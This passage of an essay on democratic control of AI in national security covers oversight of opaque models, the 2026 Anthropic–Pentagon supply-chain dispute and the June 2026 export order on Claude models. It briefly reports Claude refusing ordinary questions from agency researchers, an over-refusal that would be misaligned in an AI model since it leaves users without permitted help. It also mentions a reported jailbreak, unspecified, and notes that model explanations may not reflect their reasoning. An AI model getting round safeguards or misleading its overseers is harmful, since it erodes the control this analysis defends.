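The CIA programme gives him some support. Career officials asked for the techniques, supplied the facts that lawyers and politicians relied on, and resisted the Senate under a president who had called the techniques torture. But political appointees in the Justice Department had approved the programme, and Obama ended it by signing an order. The White House, not the CIA, decided to exclude Powell.

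Jack Goldsmith, who withdrew one of the 2002 legal opinions when he ran the Justice Department office that had issued it, had already explained the continuity differently in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that courts, Congress, inspectors general and the press had forced Bush to change many policies by 2009, so Obama inherited versions that those institutions had come to accept. Rebecca Ingber, in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), replied more directly that the bureaucracy is subject to the law and that its officials disagree with one another. They sometimes help a president and sometimes restrain him, she argued, and their influence comes from procedures that elected leaders can change.

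Glennon's critics have the stronger argument about who has the final word. Glennon is more persuasive about information, because a president who doesn't know about a decision can't overrule it. In an AGI project, only a small group of specialists would understand the system, and they would decide which of its faults to report.

### The double black box

Engineers often call an AI model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot fully explain what happens in between. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser in Joe Biden's White House, gave that name to the use of such a model by a security agency whose work is already hidden from the public. She worried that the usual overseers would be unable to tell whether the agency was acting lawfully and competently, or to get reasons for its decisions.

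Suppose a classified AI model's output indicates that a foreign laboratory is preparing a cyberattack, and the president orders a covert strike on the laboratory's computers. The analyst who ran the model sees its conclusion and perhaps a confidence score. The agency's director sees a paragraph about it, and the chair of the Senate committee hears a summary without staff in the room. If the chair asks what the warning was based on, the director may not know. The company that built the model may know more but could regard its training data as a trade secret. In the CIA case, officials concealed facts that somebody knew, but here there may be no official who knows the answer.

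The Senate inquiry depended on the CIA's records. Staff checked 20 of the agency's most prominent claims of success against cables from the time and found all 20 wrong in fundamental respects. An overseer could do something similar with a model if the agency using it kept complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and changes of instructions. But the logs might not reveal why the model gave an answer, because its own explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. The volume of text could also be a problem, since staff needed more than three years to read the CIA's six million pages and a widely used model could quickly generate that much.

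AI also has one advantage for overseers. Nobody can rerun an interrogation, and the CIA destroyed the tapes, but investigators could rerun a saved copy of a model on the same question or many variations of it. They could test whether it would obey an unlawful order without putting anyone in danger. To do this, they would need the exact version the agency had used, enough computing power and staff with the right training. A Gang of Eight briefing provides none of these, and the members could not discuss what they heard with a scientist who might help.

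Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest uses of AI in national security as Congress regulates covert action, by requiring the president's approval and notice to the committees. Such a law would improve on executive orders because it would at least identify an elected person as responsible. But as with the 2001 memorandum, a president could sign a finding that allowed an agency to use AI "for cyber defence", and officials could later decide that this included a system able to attack on its own. To prevent this, the finding would need to state what the model can do, whose instructions it follows and who may change them, and the agency would need new approval whenever any of those changed.

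## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Unlike the contractors in the CIA's programme, who did what the agency wanted, Anthropic refused a demand from the Department of Defense in early 2026. The two sides fought over the refusal in public and then in two federal courts. Anthropic's model Claude is not AGI, but the dispute was over who decides what the military may do with a powerful AI model, and both sides appealed to democracy.

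### From the contract to the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of Defense started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies signed contracts worth up to the same amount that month, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

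Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed many uses, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person taking part. Anthropic set these limits in writing, but it could not see what the department typed into Claude, and after delivery it could not alter the model or switch it off. The department did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time, and while they were in force it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

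In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

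Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products from government systems and from contractors' work for the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company could not agree "in good conscience". His statement, reprinted at length in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

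### The announcements and the written reasons

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it up to six months. He accused the company of trying to make the department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

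The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before, three days after Hegseth had called his decision final. Michael argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", had claimed an approval role in operations and had become increasingly hostile "through the press". He also feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On the morning of 4 March, however, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

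Hegseth also wrote to several congressional committees, as the law required. His letters did not describe any less drastic measures the department had considered.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under one of the statutes, but that it generally cannot be the first court to hear other claims. Anthropic therefore sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. The statutes' definitions of supply-chain risk differ by a few words, and the outcome of each case depended heavily on those words.

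| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year of enactment | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
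| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until the court decides the case. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran.

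Lin's final ruling rejected nearly everything the government had done. She held that, under the statute, a company that openly enforces the terms of a contract is not an adversary engaged in sabotage. By then the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company, which it based partly on Anthropic's criticism in the press.

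She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Hegseth had proposed to compel the company's services days before he called it a threat, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and officials had gone on to discuss using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. These actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Lin further held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. She accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier, and she rejected a separate claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

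Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the statute in her case, but the statute in his case used the word "manipulate", which in its ordinary sense need not involve a bad motive. In his view, Anthropic manipulates the product's design by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and the judges did not doubt that the company might have "noble intentions".

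Katsas then asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the main evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during a battle could cost lives. It also allowed Hegseth to end all use of Claude instead of checking each use. On free speech, according to a summary in the National Law Review, the majority found that the contract dispute had caused the exclusion, since the department had not retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy.

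Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said that "for the life of me" she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", Law & Crime reported. In her written dissent, she interpreted "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it. Lawyers often take a general phrase at the end of a list of hostile acts to cover only similar acts, so Henderson would have limited this one to intentionally subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced, even in good faith, a lawful restriction officials disliked.

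Both readings have some support. Courts usually assume that Congress means different things by different words, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary". But if every change to a product counts as manipulation, the word "maliciously" in the same sentence excludes nothing, because a function added without malice is also a change. The majority's reading is also broad. According to the National Law Review, it could cover a software company able to cut off a customer who stops paying.

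The evidence about Claude's refusals was weaker than the majority suggested. Lin found that the agency involved, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The Department of Defense also tests each new model before using it. Tests cannot anticipate every battlefield situation, so Hegseth's fear had some basis, but it would apply to any AI model he could buy.

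On speech, each court was partly right. Hegseth tied his deadline to the contract term, which supports Katsas. But Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had increased. A contract dispute alone also does not explain an order that every defence contractor cut all commercial ties with the company.

### What has happened since September

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published by the national security law publication Lawfare, criticised the majority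 for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties supported the petition. They called the process a sham in which the decision came first and the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

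While the petition is pending, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits that remained in Lin's agreed facts.

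### The case for elected control

The best argument for the government holds regardless of how Hegseth behaved. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, asked on X whether the military should answer to "our elected leaders, or corporate executives". He sells weapons to the department, but he makes a good point that the words in a limit such as "no autonomous weapons" are hard to define. Someone has to decide what counts as autonomous, or as defensive. He asked, for example, whether stationing an aircraft carrier off a hostile country's coast would count as defence. Whoever settles such cases is making military policy, and voters can eventually remove a president who settles them badly but have no vote on the chief executive of a technology company.

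In its strongest form, Michael's argument is that Congress decides by statute what the military may not do, and elected leaders and their appointees choose what to do within those limits. If a supplier adds its own prohibition, the argument goes, the military must follow a rule that no legislator voted for, and an unelected company has made public policy. Altman made the same point when he contrasted an elected government with unelected companies, and OpenAI's own contract with the department does not make that point wrong.

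Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, agreed with Luckey and added another argument. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, as Amodei had done when criticising the sale of advanced chips to China. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson argued, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He said that because AI might one day support a power that rivals the military, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or the state will either destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson did not want that to happen, and called his argument basic and brutal.

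This may well be right as a prediction, but it gives no reason to think the government would be entitled to do any of it. A military dictatorship would have the same incentive to crush a private rival, and Thompson's argument would apply equally to it. He also argues from democracy, on the grounds that Congress passes the laws, the president is elected, and Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public. He thought that AI removes practical obstacles that used to protect people from surveillance, and that the remedy was new legislation and stronger oversight. His democratic argument requires Congress to act, whereas his argument from power requires only that the government have greater force.

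### The case for the company

Anthropic's simplest defence is that no company has to sell to the military. A company that declines a contract does not rule anyone, so it needs no mandate from voters, just as a printer needs none to turn down a campaign poster. Refusal can also protect the public. Generals who disobey unlawful orders are part of the check on governments that Aschenbrenner praised, and AI may leave fewer people in a position to disobey. A supplier's right to refuse would then be one of the few checks left. This check is unreliable because it depends on the conscience of whoever runs the company, but it would disappear if the state could compel any firm to build any lawful tool.

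Amodei's second argument was that the law had fallen behind the technology. Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. Legislators who accepted the purchase of a few records had no reason to consider this, so "lawful" uses may include practices that no legislature has ever considered, and failing to prohibit a practice is a poor substitute for consenting to it. This is a strong argument against the claim that Congress had approved mass surveillance, but it does not establish that voters would draw the line where Anthropic did.

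He objected to autonomous weapons for a different reason. He said that today's models were not good enough, but he accepted that the weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. A manufacturer usually knows its product's defects better than the buyer does. As Estlund's argument about experts and bosses suggests, that knowledge entitles the company to warn the department and to decline the sale, but not to decide whether the country should have such weapons.

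The third argument, about punishment for speech, matters for public oversight as well as for Anthropic's own rights. Much of the negotiation took place in private emails, and the models run on classified systems. Voters learned what the department was asking for largely from press reports and Amodei's public statements. If a supplier can lose its business for criticising the government, the next supplier will probably keep quiet, and Congress will lose a source of information that does not depend on the department. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, evidently because they saw a wider danger.

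### How democratic the demand was

Luckey's and Michael's arguments assume that elected representatives had settled what the military may do with AI. In mid-February, before the ultimatum, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that they mostly had not. Congress had required some reports and set up some offices, but had made no substantive rules about which uses of AI the military could pursue. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, is an internal policy that a defence secretary can rewrite. General surveillance law did apply, but Congress wrote most of it long before anyone could use AI to watch millions of people.

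The phrase "any lawful use" came from Hegseth's memorandum and transferred the decision about each use to the executive branch. Its officials would decide what to do, and its lawyers would usually decide whether that was lawful, often in secret. Justice Department lawyers had approved waterboarding under the same kind of arrangement. In Böckenförde's terms, the demand had strong personal legitimacy, because voters elected Trump and the Senate confirmed Hegseth, but hardly any substantive legitimacy.

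Defenders of the demand can reply that Congress does not list the permitted uses of trucks or satellites either. It funds the armed forces, forbids certain things and leaves the rest to commanders, and it can pass a new prohibition at any time. This is how legislatures treat most equipment, but the argument is less persuasive for a tool that could make surveillance of the whole population cheap. A president who disliked a new prohibition could also veto it, as Bush did in 2008. Democratically appointed officials acted lawfully in making the demand, but Congress had not made that choice.

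Rozenshtein concluded that neither Anthropic nor the department should be writing the rules for military AI, which were emerging from haggling between a defence secretary and a chief executive "with no democratic input and no durable constraints". He argued that companies should not have to do work they find objectionable, and that the military should be free to find another supplier. He compared a supplier that kept control over how its product was used to Lockheed Martin selling the F-35 fighter and then choosing its missions. He also thought that Anthropic could not restrain the government, since the department would get unrestricted AI from someone else.

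To set aside opinions of Trump and Hegseth, Rozenshtein asked readers to imagine a more normal administration of either party in 2029. In his example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, refuses to let its model support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He argued that most people who sided with Anthropic would want that president to be able to drop xAI. He applied the same test to Anthropic's limits. Intelligence agencies might need some automated analysis of public information, and autonomous weapons might in some cases reduce casualties. He thought that reasonable people disagree about both and that Congress should decide.

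The same test also counts against the designation. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, a 2029 administration could exclude xAI from defence work because xAI's training made its model refuse a task officials wanted done. People who cheered the designation in March might then object. Rozenshtein accepted that a president could stop buying from a company, but he called the threatened designation a crippling penalty and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

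### Refusing to supply and holding a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Whether it did so depends on the difference between a refusal and a veto, which both sides blurred. A supplier that refuses to provide something leaves the state free to do the job by other means, whereas a supplier with a veto can prevent the state from acting without its agreement. Suppliers are ordinarily free to refuse, but a veto over the state is public power, and anyone who holds it should have to meet the four tests.

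A supplier's refusal can become a veto if the supplier can still stop the product after delivery, or if the state cannot find an adequate substitute in time. Anthropic could not reach or shut down a deployed model, so it did not meet the first condition. It came closer to meeting the second, because the department did depend on it, though for months at most. Until late February Anthropic was the only company whose leading models the department used in classified settings, and according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, the military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. But by 1 May, according to Harris and Cho, the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems.

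One episode does support Hegseth. Michael declared in court that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence of any other attempt to take part in operational decisions, and she noted that the offer would have relaxed the limits. Even so, it was a worse arrangement than fixed limits. Commanders who know a limit in advance can plan around it and use something else. If they have to call for permission, an executive in San Francisco takes part in the operation, and his answer might decide what happens.

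The government is as free to stop buying Claude as Anthropic is to refuse to sell it. Hegseth's post of 27 February went much further by telling thousands of companies not to deal with Anthropic for any purpose. Thompson, who had little sympathy for Amodei, noted that Anthropic depends on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all work for the department, so such an order would decimate the company. Lin held that Hegseth had no statutory power to give the order.

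With AGI, the distinction would become harder to maintain. If one lab were a year ahead of every other and the country needed its system for defence, a refusal to sell would have the effect of a veto, whatever the lab intended. Anthropic's position was defensible in 2026 partly because other companies could replace it. As a lab's lead grows, its claim to be merely a private seller weakens and Luckey's case for public control becomes stronger.

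### How the two sides score

| Test | Department of Defense | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Strong for the officials, weak for the demand, and disputed for the designation | Sufficient for refusing a sale, none for setting military rules |
| Information | Weak: classified uses, reasons written after the decision, and letters to Congress that left out the alternatives | Mixed: it published its two limits, but the public could not see the negotiations and the company could not see how the department used Claude |
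| Control | Partial: Congress had the power to set rules and had not used it, and the courts reached final rulings months later | Weak: officials could replace the company but could not lawfully change its terms without a new statute or a contested use of an old one |
| Removal | Strong on paper: the president can dismiss Hegseth, and voters can replace their representatives | None for the public: Amodei answers to a board that voters do not choose |

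The department scores higher than Anthropic on authorisation and removal, and would still do so under a stricter standard of proof. Hegseth held a public office under public rules, whereas Amodei's position came from founding a company. But the department's advantage is much smaller if the decision is judged separately from the person who made it. Trump cannot stand for president again, and voters who disliked the demand had no way to stop it before it took effect.

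The ordinary rules mattered most on the test of control. Lin's preliminary injunction came 27 days after the announcements, and agencies had by then spent weeks removing Claude. In the D.C. Circuit, the majority excused the department's failure to give Anthropic earlier notice, reasoning that hearing from the company "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision", in words that The Vanguard USA quotes from the petition. That may be true of Hegseth. But a rule that officials must listen before they act protects people mainly when the officials have already made up their minds, and the majority's reasoning treats breaking the rule as harmless in those cases.

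## The June 2026 export order and the Super Intelligence Force

While Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain designation were still pending, the federal government used a different power against the company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its newest models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to keep them from foreigners. That autumn, President Trump made a voluntary agreement with six technology companies and set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The security agencies' claim to democratic legitimacy depends partly on how much Congress was involved in these actions.

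### Eighteen days without the models

The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, shared one underlying system. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States.

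Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people with access in the hundreds of millions.

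Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, the public relied mostly on Anthropic's account of the order.

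### What counts as an export

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which Congress rewrote in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The bureau can impose this requirement by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

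Under a "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the law fitted a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But an ordinary user of Claude receives only answers to her questions, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of technology. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website.

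The government's best answer is the danger of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. That is a good argument about the regulation's wording, but it does not make distillation less dangerous.

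The breadth of the order was harder to defend than the power behind it. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order applied to Canadians as well as Russians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide. Congress had also limited the courts by exempting decisions under the 2018 Act from the main statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers.

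### The government's justification

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest defence of the order. In his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the fault made a cyber weapon operable and the government turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who also said the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause. If this account is accurate, the government had a strong reason to act quickly, because a cyberattack can do its damage in hours, long before Congress could respond. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable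 risks.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order in July before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. He added that "is informed" letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The order therefore lacked the usual checks inside the executive branch.

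Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting that every other model it tested, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but objected that the government had used a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. He called on Congress to set standards and a defined process. In a letter of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, raised issues that such standards might cover (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had required, whether it had judged other companies'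 models in the same way, what would make it lift the controls and who would decide. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 Act requires. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hear some in a classified meeting.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his public explanation that the bureau had evaluated the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands.

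Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on releasing current and future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke those promises. Without a vote in Congress, a cabinet secretary and a company thus agreed on terms for releasing models that did not yet exist. Personal relations may also have mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction, and that his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead.

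The export order also put pressure on labs to accept reviews that were officially voluntary. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which led to the voluntary reviews of new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the president's framework. A voluntary review backed by that threat works much like a licensing system, except that no legislature has written the conditions for a licence. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish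 its framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

### The accord and the Force

Executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed an agreement with Trump at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities through internal teams, hire independent auditors and set up an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site. They also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking other people's computers. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no sign that it has legal force.

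In early December the companies discussed next steps with officials. They promised to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the White House said they wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. That committee will judge whether the companies have kept to the accord, but the reported terms include no penalty for a company that has not.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, so the phrase in the new bodies' names does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

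Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

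Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the Force's charter, which is known from press reports. The Force has 120 days, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to report on AI's risks to banking, energy, farming, water and other sectors, as well as on civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also consider whether labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. The reported terms include no budget and no power to give companies orders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

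Her objection is weaker because the Force can only advise. A president needs no statute to ask his officials for a report, and the Constitution expressly lets him require written opinions from the heads of departments. The Senate has confirmed Clayton and all three vice chairs. But Congress created Clayton's post in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies, and he now leads work on farming and banks. Wiles needed no Senate confirmation, and presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest aides do not have to testify to Congress.

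The Force's meetings may also stay closed. A 1972 law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to meet in public. But in a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the law does not apply if the outsiders have no vote. The charter reportedly lists Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants, which may be enough to avoid the requirement.

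The Justice Department has its own task force, created by a memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November, according to the National Law Review (2026). It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which to pursue, advises on legislation and acts as the department's contact with the Force. It has also absorbed an earlier group set up to challenge AI laws passed by elected state legislators.

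Prosecutors must, on request, notify the task force when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. They do not appear to need its approval. This could prevent two offices from bringing contradictory cases. However, the attorney general or officials he chooses run the task force, so political appointees could learn of an investigation into a lab while it is still easy to discourage. Defence lawyers could also appeal to the task force as well as to prosecutors, which could help a company on good terms with the White House more than anything in the accord.

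### Executive dominance

Scholars use the term executive dominance for the tendency of presidents to decide national security matters with little effective check from Congress or the courts. In *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), the historian Arthur Schlesinger traced its growth mainly to wars and foreign crises, in which presidents took over powers that the Constitution gives to Congress, and Congress let them. Secrecy then protected their decisions from debate, and Richard Nixon turned the same claims to power against opponents at home. The export order partly fits this account because Lutnick used a rule about foreign military intelligence, and American households lost a commercial product as a result.

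In *The National Security Constitution* (1990), the law professor Harold Koh explained why the pattern persists. He wrote the book after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan's aides secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to help Nicaraguan rebels, although Congress had banned such aid. Koh argued that presidents act first because one person can decide quickly. Congress usually goes along because it drafts laws loosely, rarely has the votes to override a veto and often lacks the will to confront a president. Courts defer by refusing to hear cases or by ruling for the president.

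In June Lutnick acted first, and members of Congress responded with a letter and a hearing. The controls ended before the courts had much time to act. Koh's career also supports his theory. As the State Department's legal adviser in 2011, he defended Barack Obama's claim that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities", which would have required Congress's approval after 60 days. If even Koh argued this way in office, a more scrupulous president would probably not solve the problem.

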